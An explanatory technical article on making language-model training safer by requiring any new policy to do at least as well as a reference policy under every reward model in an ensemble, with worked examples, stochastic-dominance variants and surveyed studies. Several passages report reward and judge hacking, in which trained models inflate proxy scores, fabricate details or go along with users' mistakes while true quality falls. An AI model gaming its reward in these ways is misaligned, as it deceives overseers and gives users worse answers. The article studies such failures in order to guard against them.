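# Requiring a policy to improve on a baseline under every plausible reward model

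## Reward models, reference policies and ensembles

A reward model is a learned function that scores an answer to a prompt as a stand-in for what people want. Developers fit reward models to human judgments, then train a language model to give answers that score highly. The reward model scores some answers wrongly, and training tends to favour those it scores too highly. One safeguard is to keep several candidate reward models and accept a change to the language model only if the changed version does at least as well as the existing one under every candidate.

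A policy is the rule, possibly random, that determines a system's output for each input. For a language model, it is the probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The reference policy, or baseline, is the existing policy that developers compare a new one against. The true reward is the score the designers would endorse, which nobody observes in full. A policy's expected reward is its average score across the prompts it will receive and the answers it might give to each. One policy can therefore have a higher expected reward than another and still give worse answers to some prompts.

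### Fitting scores to comparisons

The usual training data are comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt x and two answers, y₁ and y₂, and says which is better. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects these choices to a score r:

P(annotator prefers y₂ to y₁) = σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The chance of winning a comparison depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% with a lead of one point, and 95% with a lead of three. To fit the reward model, developers replace the output layer of a pretrained language model with one that produces a single number, then adjust the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula.

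The choices are noisy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts the usual rate of agreement between human annotators at 60–75%. No amount of data can fix the absolute level of the scores either, because adding a constant to the scores of all answers to one prompt doesn't change the predicted probabilities of the choices, as *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out. Two reward models can fit the comparisons equally well while one scores the answers to a prompt around 2 and the other around 12. Taking the lowest score across several models then makes no sense, so Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty that pulls the scores of each pair of answers towards zero. Comparing two policies under the same reward model avoids this problem, because the constant enters both averages and cancels.

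### Optimizing a policy against the score

Best-of-n sampling selects among a policy's answers without changing its weights. The policy generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. A larger n means stronger selection. Researchers measure how far this selection has moved the policy with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over answers from the new policy, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The divergence is zero when the policies are identical. For best-of-n, the standard formula is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is strictly an upper bound and comes to about 1.8 for n = 16 and 4.5 for n = 256.

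Reinforcement learning does change the weights. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high scorers more probable, over hundreds or thousands of small updates. To keep the policy from drifting arbitrarily far, developers subtract a KL penalty and maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the new policy, π₀ is the reference policy (typically the model after training on example answers) and β sets the strength of the penalty. When the reward model is trained on human comparisons, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The best policy under this objective gives each answer its probability under π₀ multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) restate this result in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. If one answer scores two points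 above another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 7 when β = 1 and about 55 when β = 0.5.

Under the same formula, an answer whose score is two points too high gains exactly as much as an answer that is two points better. The penalty's weakness is that it restrains all movement away from π₀, whether or not the reward model scores the answers correctly. Eisenstein and colleagues make this criticism and add that designers want the policy to move when they can be confident of an improvement.

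### Overoptimization

Overoptimization is the phase in which further training raises the learned reward while the true reward falls. Observing it requires a measure of the true reward, but collecting human labels throughout a training run costs too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, optimized policies against the smaller models, and tracked both the smaller models' scores and the gold scores.

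The small model's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed d(a − b·d) under best-of-n, a parabola with its peak at d = a/2b, and d(a − b·log d) under reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the parabola using data up to n = 1,000 before running the experiment up to n = 60,000, so it was a real prediction. The coefficient b, which governs the decline, shrank as the reward models grew. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) later fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model.

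If the learned score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting high scorers would partly select for noise. The gold score would then rise less than the learned score, but it would still rise. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in the gold score to answers unlike those in the training data. In their example, if longer answers were better throughout the comparisons, the reward model keeps adding points for length after extra length has stopped helping. This error is systematic, so a second reward model protects against it only if it extrapolates differently.

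In these experiments, the KL penalty did not raise the gold score reached at a given distance from the starting policy. It acted much like stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that these results could depend heavily on the settings. The experiments also measure only the gap between the reward model and the labels, so they leave out any error that arises when human labels differ from what people want.

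The reward now often comes from different sources than it did in 2022. In mathematics and coding, a program can check the final answer or run a test suite. For open-ended questions, many developers use a language model as the judge, often with a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria written for each prompt. The judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

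Models trained with rubrics can still overoptimize. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions with a weaker judge. Every 20 steps, both that judge and a stronger one graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The two scores rose together until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. It then declined while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak.

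Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, repeated the gold-model experiment with small policies and Bradley–Terry reward models from the Qwen and Llama families. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in learned reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward, but gold reward levelled off instead of collapsing. They attribute this to the KL penalty. An exploratory run with a looser penalty did show a larger decline, which fits the older interpretation of the penalty as a form of early stopping. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), by Haosen Wang, true performance hardly rose even early in training. One policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, was trained on school arithmetic with no KL penalty, using rewards from a 3-billion-parameter judge that had no answer key. On unseen problems, the share of its answers that the judge accepted went from 69% to 90%, while the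 share that were correct went from 61% to 59%. The same training recipe with correctness as the reward raised accuracy by about five points.

A stronger judge reduces reward hacking considerably. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies against a weak and a strong judge and checked the results with a panel of three frontier models. Among the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met, they measured the share that the panel unanimously rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. Even with the strong judge, though, evaluators who worked without the rubric preferred the model from before training, while those who used it preferred the trained model. The trained model's answers had become more complete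 but less factually correct, less concise and less relevant.

Except in the arithmetic case, these experiments use a stronger model's judgments as a stand-in for true quality, and the policies are small by current standards. The direction of the gap is therefore more reliable than its exact size. In each case, the training score overstated the improvement. Whether quality then falls, levels off or never rises depends on the judge, the penalty and the length of training.

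*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) suggests that more data would close the gap only slowly. The paper derives a limit on the true improvement that M comparisons can support. This limit grows with the square root of log M, and experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model show the same pattern. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the square root of log M by only 1.4. The experiments used no human labels and tested selection among sampled answers rather than policy training, so the result may not fully carry over. Still, designers should expect their reward model to contain errors that nobody has located.

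### Several reviewers in place of one

A standard reward model gives one number per answer and no indication of how far to trust it, as Hahami and colleagues note. An ensemble is a finite collection of reward models, called members, each of which gives its own number. Coste and colleagues built a simple ensemble of five members, all fitted to the same comparisons, that differed only in the random starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. The plausible set, a more general idea, contains every reward the designers still consider possible. It can be a finite ensemble or an infinite family, such as all rewards that explain the comparisons nearly as well as the best one does.

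The proposal resembles the caution of a publisher who will replace a textbook chapter only if each of three reviewers finds the new version no worse than the old one. Suppose the reviewers give the old chapter 6, 7 and 5 out of ten, and the new one 9, 8 and 4. The publisher rejects the new chapter because the third reviewer thinks it worse, even though the average mark rises from 6 to 7. A more modest revision with marks of 7, 7 and 5 would be accepted. Differences in how severely the reviewers mark don't matter, because each reviewer compares the two versions on their own scale.

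The requirement is that the new policy's expected reward be at least the reference policy's under every reward model in the plausible set. The reference policy always meets this requirement, so it can be kept if no better policy is found. If one of the reward models matches the true reward, any policy that meets the requirement is at least as good as the reference policy under the true reward, even if we don't know which model is correct.

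This requirement may rule out every worthwhile change. Suppose a chapter could be revised only if every reviewer preferred the new version. If one reviewer wanted it shorter, another wanted it longer and neither cared about anything else, every change of length would fail and the old chapter would stay. A single eccentric reviewer could also block a revision that readers would welcome. Coste and colleagues acknowledge a similar drawback in a related method, which trains the policy on the lowest score that any reward model in the ensemble gives.

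Requiring improvement under every reward model protects against an error only if at least one of the models does not share it. The experiment by Wang, Du and colleagues found both shared and unshared errors. They fitted a Qwen reward model and a Llama reward model to comparisons from a common pool and matched their accuracy at 79.8%. On answers from the untrained Qwen policy, the Qwen reward model scored invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns above admissions of uncertainty, while the Llama reward model did not. But when a question suggested a wrong answer, both models scored answers that adopted the suggestion about as highly as those that did not, although the gold reward scored the answers that adopted it 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower. Requiring improvement under both models would therefore not have stopped a policy from going along with its users' mistakes.

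## What improvement under every reward model means

A publisher with three reviewers can compare two chapters mark by mark, but comparing two policies means comparing averages over many prompts and answers. Write J_r(π) for the expected reward of policy π under reward model r. The gain of a new policy π over the reference policy π₀ is

G_r(π) = J_r(π) − J_r(π₀)

The requirement is that G_r(π) ≥ 0 for every r in the plausible set R. Both averages use the same distribution of prompts.

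In this form the requirement accepts a policy that changes nothing. The strict version demands G_r(π) > 0 for every r. A version in between demands that no gain be negative and at least one be positive. Designers who want the best acceptable policy, and not just any acceptable one, can look for the policy whose smallest gain is largest:

max_π min_{r∈R} [J_r(π) − J_r(π₀)]

The reference policy has a gain of zero under every r, so this maximum is at least zero, and any policy that attains it meets the requirement.

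Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, posed this problem for a company that wants to replace its current strategy but has only an imperfect model of how the world will respond. They assume that the rewards are known and the responses uncertain, though they call the extension to estimated rewards straightforward. One of their examples shows why the search has to include policies that choose between actions at random. The baseline earns 2 under one model of the world and 1 under another. One alternative action earns 3 and 1, and another earns 2 and 2. Each alternative gains a point under one model and nothing under the other, so neither improves on the baseline under both. Choosing between them by coin toss earns 2.5 and 1.5 on average, which is half a point more than the baseline under each model.

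In each comparison, the same r appears on both sides. A more conservative test asks whether the new policy's lowest expected reward is at least the baseline's highest:

min_{r∈R} J_r(π) ≥ max_{r∈R} J_r(π₀)

Petrik and colleagues point out that even the baseline may fail this test when compared with itself. The textbook chapter with marks of 6, 7 and 5 would fail because its lowest mark, 5, is less than its highest, 7. The test treats differences in how harshly the reviewers mark as uncertainty about the chapter.

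### Mean, max-min and minimax regret

Suppose an ensemble has two members. Model 1 gives the reference policy an expected reward of 10 and the new policy 6. Model 2 gives them 1 and 5. The new policy's gains are −4 and +4, so it does not meet the requirement. The table shows what four criteria choose from these two policies and any random mixture of them. The last column shows the choices after subtracting 9 from all of model 1's scores, which turns its 10 and 6 into 1 and −3.

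| Criterion | Formula | Original scores | After subtracting 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest mean over K members | max_π (1/K) Σᵢ J_{rᵢ}(π) | Tie (5.5 each) | Tie (1 each) |
| Max-min | max_π min_r J_r(π) | New policy (5 against 1) | Reference policy (1 against −3) |
| Minimax regret | min_π max_r [max_π′ J_r(π′) − J_r(π)] | Even mixture | Even mixture |
| Largest smallest gain | max_π min_r [J_r(π) − J_r(π₀)] | Reference policy | Reference policy |

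When rewards are averaged, a gain under one reward model can offset a loss under another. A policy that meets the requirement never has a lower mean reward than the baseline, but a policy with a higher mean may still fail the requirement. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. One answer beats a reference answer 90% of the time on each property. Another beats it 45% of the time on the first property and 99% on the second. Relative to the reference answer, the Bradley–Terry scores are 2.2 and 2.2 for the balanced answer and −0.2 and 4.6 for the lopsided one. Both pairs add up to 4.4, so training on the sum favors neither answer. Requiring improvement over the reference answer on both properties would rule out the lopsided one.

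Wang and colleagues deal with this by transforming each score so that it flattens out above the reference answer's level. Training on the transformed scores then favours the balanced answer by a factor of about 1.8. Offsetting a small loss in one property now takes a larger gain in the other, but a large enough gain can still do it.

Max-min behaves differently again. With the original scores, both policies score lowest under model 2, so max-min chooses the new policy and ignores the four points it loses under model 1. Once model 1's scores are lowered by 9 points, the new policy scores lowest under model 1, and max-min chooses the baseline instead, even though the policies are the same and both versions of model 1 fit the annotators' comparisons equally well.

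Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, subtract a baseline for this reason. They count a reward function as plausible if it fits the recorded preferences nearly as well as the best-fitting one. For each policy, they find the smallest gain over a reference distribution of behaviour under any plausible reward function, then choose the policy for which that gain is largest. They generally recommend using the distribution that produced one of the two items in each comparison as the reference.

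Another line of work subtracts a baseline to ensure that the learned policy does no worse than the baseline. *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced the idea as "relative pessimism", with the policy that had collected the data as the baseline. *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues, 2023) extended it to any reference policy and illustrated it with a row of five cells. An agent starts in the middle and receives a reward of 0.1 at the left end or 1.0 at the right end. The data contain only moves to the left, while the reference policy always goes right. A typical cautious method goes left, because the data cover only that route. But some of the models that fit the data also assign a high reward to the right end, and under those models going left is much worse than following the reference policy.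 Maximizing the smallest gain over the reference policy therefore keeps the agent going right, where it receives 1.0 instead of the cautious method's 0.1.

Caution about total reward and caution about improvement can also lead an agent to take opposite risks. In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020), Brown, Niekum and Petrik had an agent learn from one demonstration on a grid of red and white cells. The demonstrator used only white cells, and the penalties for both colours were unknown. The researchers drew 2,000 reward functions consistent with the demonstration and optimized the average over the worst 5% of them, a milder criterion than the single worst case. The agent took a shortcut through a red cell when they optimized total reward, but avoided red completely when they optimized the gain over the demonstrator. Some of the worst reward functions for total reward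 penalize white cells nearly as much as red ones, so a short route limits the loss. Subtracting the demonstrator's reward removes much of that shared penalty. This leaves the risk that red is far worse than white, a penalty the demonstrator never incurred.

Minimax regret also compares policies under one reward at a time, so adding a constant doesn't affect it. It compares each policy with the best policy for each reward, whereas the requirement uses one baseline throughout. In the two-model example, minimax regret picks the even mixture, which earns 8 under model 1 and 3 under model 2, 2 points less than the best available under each. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) describes the guarantee that, whichever feasible reward is correct, no other policy does better by more than the computed regret. But the mixture earns 2 points less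 than the reference policy under model 1. Minimax regret can therefore be used where the requirement rules out too many policies, if some losses against the baseline are acceptable.

### Shifting and rescaling the scores

The example generalizes. Take a reward model r and form another by multiplying all its scores by a positive number a and adding a constant c(x) that may differ from prompt to prompt:

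r′(x, y) = a·r(x, y) + c(x)

Averaging over prompts and answers gives J_r′(π) = a·J_r(π) + E[c(x)]. The last term doesn't depend on the policy, so it disappears when we subtract the baseline:

G_r′(π) = a·G_r(π)

Since a is positive, the gain keeps its sign, so making such a change to any member doesn't affect whether a policy meets the requirement.

The constants cancel only if both policies receive the same prompts. In a long conversation, what the user writes next depends on the previous answer, so two policies can receive different prompts with different constants. Treating the whole conversation as one answer to its opening message makes the constants cancel again, provided the reward model scores the conversation as a whole.

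Most ensemble methods for training language models have no such protection. Hahami and colleagues show that three common rules (the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance) are limits or approximations of a single formula. That formula uses the members' scores for one answer without subtracting a baseline. Suppose that each policy in the two-model example always gives the same answer to a single prompt. The variance of the members' scores is 40.5 for the reference answer and 0.5 for the new one. If 9 is subtracted from model 1's scores, the variances become 0 and 32. A penalty on variance would therefore discourage the reference answer before the subtraction and the new answer after it. The penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues added reduces this problem.

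Centring removes it more directly, by subtracting the average score of the reference policy's own answers for each member and each prompt. The reference policy then has an expected reward of zero under every member, so max-min on the centred scores maximizes the smallest gain. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) gets the same effect by restricting its plausible set to rewards with the same mean and spread under the reference policy. Because the baseline's reward is the same throughout the set, the paper's max-min objective also maximizes the smallest gain. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (2024) describes a similar, practical method for language model training. The base model answers each training prompt several times in advance, the reward model scores those answers, and training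 uses their scores to penalize the reward for new answers.

Unlike shifting, rescaling one reward model's scores can change how acceptable policies rank by their smallest gain. Suppose policy A gains 1 point under model 1 and 4 under model 2, while policy B gains 3 and 2. B ranks higher because its smallest gain is 2, against 1 for A. If model 1's scores are multiplied by ten, A's gains become 10 and 4 and B's become 30 and 2, so A ranks higher. Both policies meet the requirement before and after rescaling. One way to fix the units is to give every reward the same spread under the reference policy, as Liu and colleagues do.

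Whether comparisons can determine the reward's units depends on how annotators make mistakes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that even unlimited comparisons would not determine the reward's scale if annotators never erred. If annotators err as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the same amount of data would reveal the size of each difference in reward, because larger differences produce fewer mistakes. Skalse and colleagues warn that this result relies very heavily on the exact form of the noise.

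If comparisons show only the order of the answers, whether a policy meets the requirement can depend on an arbitrary choice of scores. Suppose the reference policy always gives an answer that scores 2, while the new policy gives answers that score 0 and 3 equally often. The new policy averages 1.5 and fails. Squaring the scores preserves their order but turns 2, 0 and 3 into 4, 0 and 9. The new policy then averages 4.5 against the reference policy's 4 and passes. Comparing whole distributions of scores instead of averages can remove this dependence.

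Even when the Bradley–Terry model is correct, its units measure how reliably people prefer one answer to another, which may differ from how much the difference matters to them. Wang and colleagues note that raising an answer's chance of beating the reference answer from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 points to its reward, though a person would hardly notice the change if the reference answer is already good. Suppose a new policy makes that improvement on one of two equally common prompts, while on the other its chance of beating the reference answer falls from 50% to 12%, a loss of 2.0 points. The average gain is about 0.16 points, so the policy passes under this reward model, although users would notice mainly the deterioration.

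A stricter requirement, that the gain be non-negative on every prompt, prevents this. Changing the reward scale by a different amount on each prompt doesn't affect which policies pass. But a small loss on one rare prompt is enough to reject a policy, and designers need many sampled answers per prompt to tell a real loss from chance.

### What meeting the requirement secures

A policy that meets the requirement under a handful of members also meets it under infinitely many other rewards. Take members r₁ to r_K, give each a weight wᵢ that is zero or positive, and add the weighted scores together. Expected reward is an average, so the gain under the combined reward is the weighted sum of the separate gains:

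G_{Σwᵢrᵢ}(π) = Σᵢ wᵢ·G_{rᵢ}(π) ≥ 0

If a new policy is at least as good as the old one under both a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model, it is at least as good under every weighted sum of the two. The designers therefore don't need to know how much users care about helpfulness relative to harmlessness.

The weights on the reward models must not be negative. If both models add points for length and the true reward subtracts them, a gain under both models doesn't guarantee a gain in the true reward. The weights must also be the same for all prompts. Suppose the true reward follows model 1 on medical questions and model 2 on programming questions. A policy could score worse under model 1 on medicine and under model 2 on programming, yet improve on average under each model, because gains under model 1 on programming and model 2 on medicine could outweigh those losses. Only the stricter,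 prompt-by-prompt form covers weights that vary with the prompt.

In general the true reward r\* will not be an exact combination of the members. Whatever is left over can go into an error term e:

r\*(x, y) = Σᵢ wᵢ·rᵢ(x, y) + c(x) + e(x, y)

Subtracting the baseline removes c(x), as before, and leaves

G_{r\*}(π) = Σᵢ wᵢ·G_{rᵢ}(π) + J_e(π) − J_e(π₀) ≥ J_e(π) − J_e(π₀)

The true gain is at least the change in the expected value of e. An error that affects both policies equally does no harm, however large, but moving towards answers whose combined score is too high can do harm. If the true reward is in the set, we can give it a weight of one, which makes e zero. This recovers the guarantee that Bhardwaj and colleagues prove for their method in this case.

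For an example with a non-zero error, suppose the true reward is the average of two members, minus one point whenever an answer agrees with a user's mistake. The new policy gains 0.3 under one member and 0.1 under the other, an average of 0.2. If it also agrees with mistakes in 40% of its answers, up from 10%, the expected value of e falls by 0.3. The policy then meets the requirement even though its true reward falls by 0.1.

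A margin offers some protection. If every member shows a gain of at least m and the weights add up to W, the combined gain is at least W·m, so the true reward can fall only if the expected value of e falls by more than W·m. This is a good reason to prefer the policy whose smallest gain across the members is largest over one that just passes, though it assumes the units are sensible.

Staying close to the reference policy also limits the damage. If e never exceeds ε points in either direction, Pinsker's inequality, a standard result relating KL divergence to differences in probability, bounds the fall in its expected value by

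ε·√(2·KL(π ‖ π₀))

At a divergence of 0.02, the fall is at most 0.2ε. At 4.5, the standard figure for best-of-256 sampling, the formula gives a limit of 3ε, but the average of e can never change by more than 2ε. The bound is therefore useful only for updates smaller than those in many experiments.

The true reward can be split between the weighted members and the error e in more than one way. If every weight is zero, e is the whole true reward up to a constant for each prompt, and the inequality reduces to the true gain being equal to itself. The guarantee is informative when some choice of weights leaves an error that changes little between the two policies. The members' scores alone cannot establish this, because e contains exactly what the weighted members leave out.

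### Chains of updates

Training usually proceeds through many updates, each of which starts from the previous policy. Suppose π₁ meets the requirement relative to π₀, and π₂ meets it relative to π₁. For every r in the set,

J_r(π₂) − J_r(π₀) = [J_r(π₂) − J_r(π₁)] + [J_r(π₁) − J_r(π₀)] ≥ 0

Both brackets are non-negative, so π₂ also meets the requirement relative to π₀. The same addition works for any number of accepted updates, so the final policy never scores below the first baseline under any reward model in the plausible set, provided that the set and the prompt distribution stay fixed.

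The set of reward models often changes because developers retrain them on the answers of newer policies. The guarantee then holds only for models that were in the set at every step. Suppose the first update is checked under model A alone and gains 1 point there, but would have lost 3 under model B. The developers then replace A with B, and the second update gains 1 point under B but loses 2 under A. Each update passed its own check, yet the final policy is 1 point below the original under A and 2 points below it under B. Developers can prevent this by keeping old models in the set or by comparing the final policy with the original under both models.

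Small tolerances add up in a similar way. Developers estimate gains from samples of answers, so an update that appears to break even may lose a little. If each of 100 updates loses 0.02 points under the same member, the total loss is 2 points. The error term also accumulates. The bound for the whole chain depends on how much the expected value of e changes from the first policy to the last, and many small changes in the same direction can add up to a large one.

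Replacing the baseline with an improved policy also narrows the choice of later policies. Suppose policy A gains 3 points over the original baseline under model 1 and nothing under model 2, while policy B gains 2 points under both. Both are acceptable at first. Once developers adopt A as the new baseline, B is no longer acceptable, because it scores 1 point lower than A under model 1.

Neither of those two policies improves on the other under every plausible reward model, and the same is true of the reference and new policies in the two-model example. Mean reward and max-min can rank any two policies, counting ties, but this requirement leaves many pairs unranked. In those cases, the developers keep the policy they already have.

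## Requiring a better distribution of scores under every reward model

A test based on average scores can depend on an arbitrary choice of scale, as the earlier example with squared scores showed. Comparing whole distributions avoids this problem. In that example, the reference policy always scores 2, so it is always above 1, while the new policy scores 0 or 3 and is above 1 only half the time. Any rescaling that keeps the scores in order, applied to the threshold of 1 as well, leaves these frequencies unchanged.

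### First-order and second-order dominance

Take one reward model r, draw a prompt at random and let a policy π answer it. Write F_π(t) for the probability that r gives the answer a score of t or less. The new policy π has first-order stochastic dominance over the reference policy π₀ if

F_π(t) ≤ F_π₀(t) for every threshold t

The new policy is then at least as likely as the old one to score above any given threshold. Equivalently, every percentile of the new policy's scores is at least as high as the same percentile of the old policy's.

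This condition applies as strictly to the best answers as to the worst. Suppose the reference policy scores 2 or 8 with equal probability and a new policy always scores 6. The new policy has a higher average and a much higher worst score, but it fails the condition because the reference policy scores above 7 half the time and the new one never does.

Second-order stochastic dominance accepts this policy. It compares the areas under the two curves up to each threshold:

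∫₋∞ᵗ F_π(s) ds ≤ ∫₋∞ᵗ F_π₀(s) ds for every threshold t

The area up to t equals E[max(t − r, 0)], the average amount by which scores fall short of t, counting scores above t as zero shortfall. With a threshold of 6, the average shortfall is 2 points for the reference policy and zero for the new one. With a threshold of 8, it is 3 points for the reference policy and 2 for the new one.

*A Cutting Surface Method for Uncertain Linear Programs* (Homem-de-Mello and Mehrotra, 2008) explains that each condition has an equivalent form in terms of how someone might value the scores. First-order dominance holds exactly when the new policy has at least as high an expected value as the baseline under every non-decreasing valuation u of the scores. Second-order dominance requires this only for valuations that are also concave, meaning each extra point adds no more value than the one before.

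The first equivalence can be shown using step valuations, which are worth 1 above some threshold t and 0 otherwise. The expected value of a step is the probability of scoring above t, so requiring improvement under every step gives the condition on F. Conversely, any non-decreasing valuation can be built by adding steps of various heights, and if no step loses expected value, neither does the sum. For second-order dominance, the steps are replaced by valuations that rise steadily up to t and then stay flat.

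First-order dominance implies second-order dominance, which implies a mean at least as high. *Learning to Optimize with Stochastic Dominance Constraints* states the general rule that dominance of any order implies dominance of the next. *Higher-Order Stochastic Dominance Constraints in Optimization* (2025) defines the higher orders by raising each shortfall to a power before averaging. Each higher order puts more emphasis on the worst outcomes, and more policies satisfy it.

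### When the true reward is a rescaled score

Applied to a reward model, the first equivalence says that π dominates π₀ in the first-order sense under r exactly when

J_{h(r)}(π) ≥ J_{h(r)}(π₀) for every non-decreasing function h

First-order dominance under every member is therefore the expected-reward requirement applied to a much larger set: every member and all its increasing transformations. If the true reward is an increasing transformation of one member, the new policy is at least as good as the old one, even if nobody knows which member or which transformation. This guarantee depends on that member ranking the answers correctly. If it ranks a fabricated citation above an honest admission of ignorance, so does every increasing transformation of it.

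Second-order dominance gives the same protection when the transformation is concave. A convex transformation can make a few excellent answers outweigh consistently good ones. In the example with scores of 2, 8 and 6, the new policy still has the higher average after squaring, 36 to 34, but falls behind after cubing, 216 to 260.

Both conditions also reject the earlier policy that was barely noticeably better on one prompt and clearly worse on another, because its lowest score fell from 0 to about −2.

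Dominance has a weakness that the expected-reward requirement avoids, because the undetermined constant for each prompt cancels from a difference in averages but not from a comparison of distributions. Suppose that two prompts are equally common, and that the reference policy scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second, while the new policy scores 1 and 0. The two distributions are identical, so the new policy passes. Adding 10 to every score on the second prompt changes the reference policy's scores to 0 and 11 and the new policy's to 1 and 10. The new policy then fails because it never scores as high as 11.

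Subtracting the reference policy's average score on each prompt, as in the centring described earlier, removes the constants. The reference policy then scores 0 on both prompts and the new policy scores 1 and −1, so the new policy fails whatever the constants were. But this assumes that a point above the reference average means the same on every prompt. Designers can avoid that assumption by requiring dominance on each prompt separately, which allows the true reward to be a different increasing function of the score on each prompt. As with averages, a single prompt can then block a change.

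### Separate improvements may not add up

Unlike improvement in expected reward, dominance under each member doesn't carry over to non-negative combinations of the members. Suppose each policy gives one of two answers, with equal probability:

| Policy and answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, first answer | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reference, second answer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| New, first answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
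| New, second answer | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

Under either model alone, the reference policy scores 0 or 1 and the new policy scores 0 or 1.1, so the new policy dominates in the first-order sense. But the sum of the two models' scores is always 1 under the reference policy and is 0 half the time under the new one, which rules out first-order dominance for the sum. Second-order dominance fails too, because the average shortfall below 1 rises from 0 to 0.5. The average of the sum still increases from 1 to 1.1, as the expected-reward guarantee implies.

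Each reward model's distribution shows how often high and low scores occur, but not whether the two models score the same answers low. Each of the reference policy's answers has one strength, whereas one of the new policy's answers has both and the other has neither.

This matters for some true rewards and not for others. First-order dominance under every member guarantees improvement for any reward of the form

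h₁(r₁) + h₂(r₂) + … + h_K(r_K)

where each hᵢ is non-decreasing, since the expected value of each term cannot fall. The guarantee stops where the value of one score depends on another. If users need a total of at least 1 and get nothing from a lower total, the reference policy always satisfies them and the new one does so half the time. If an answer is as good as its better score, the average falls from 1 to 0.55.

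Homem-de-Mello and Mehrotra show that if the members' scores are statistically independent under both policies, second-order dominance on each member's score implies second-order dominance on every non-negative weighted sum of the scores. Scores from reward models fitted to the same comparisons are unlikely to be independent, because the models tend to give high scores to the same answers.

### Dominance for every weighting

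The remedy from optimization theory is to require dominance for the combinations themselves. Choose a set W of weightings, and require that for every w in W the combined score

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K

have second-order dominance under the new policy over the same combined score under the reference policy. If W contains all non-negative weightings, designers don't need to know the members' relative units. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński studied this version in 2009, and Homem-de-Mello and Mehrotra extended it to any set of weightings that linear inequalities can describe. A smaller set, such as weights between 40% and 60% on each of two models, rules out fewer policies.

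Even a small set of this kind contains infinitely many weightings, each with infinitely many thresholds. Homem-de-Mello and Mehrotra prove that a finite number of checks is enough when the scores take finitely many values, as they do in any sample. For a given weighting, designers need to check only the thresholds that equal the combined scores of the reference policy's outcomes. They need to check only the weightings at the corner points of certain regions. These regions depend on W and the reference policy's scores, so designers can in principle list the weightings before training the new policy.

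In the two-model example, the list contains model 1 alone, model 2 alone and the equal weighting, at which the reference policy's two answers tie. The new policy passes the first two checks but fails the third. With equal weights, the reference policy always scores 0.5, while the new policy scores 0 half the time and so has an average shortfall of 0.25.

The list can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Homem-de-Mello and Mehrotra therefore use a cutting-surface method, which adds checks only when they prove necessary:

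1. Start with one weighting and find the best solution that satisfies its constraints.
2. Search the other weightings and thresholds for a violation.
3. If there is a violation, add the corresponding constraint and solve the problem again.
4. If there is none, stop, because the current solution satisfies the requirement for every weighting.

The method finishes after finitely many rounds. The search in step 2 is the hard part because the problem is non-convex, so a local search can miss a violation. The paper develops a branch-and-cut algorithm to solve it exactly. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the constraints from mixed weightings are redundant when the uncertain quantities are independent, but when the same quantities move together, one of these constraints lowers the best attainable value of one objective from 290 to at most 280.

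These results assume that outcomes are linear in the quantities being chosen, as a portfolio's return is linear in the amounts invested. A language model's scores are not linear in its weights, so the method isn't guaranteed to find the best solution when used to train the model. The search step could still check a finished policy against a sample of scored answers. With two reward models, this means scanning the possible weightings of the two, which lie along a line.

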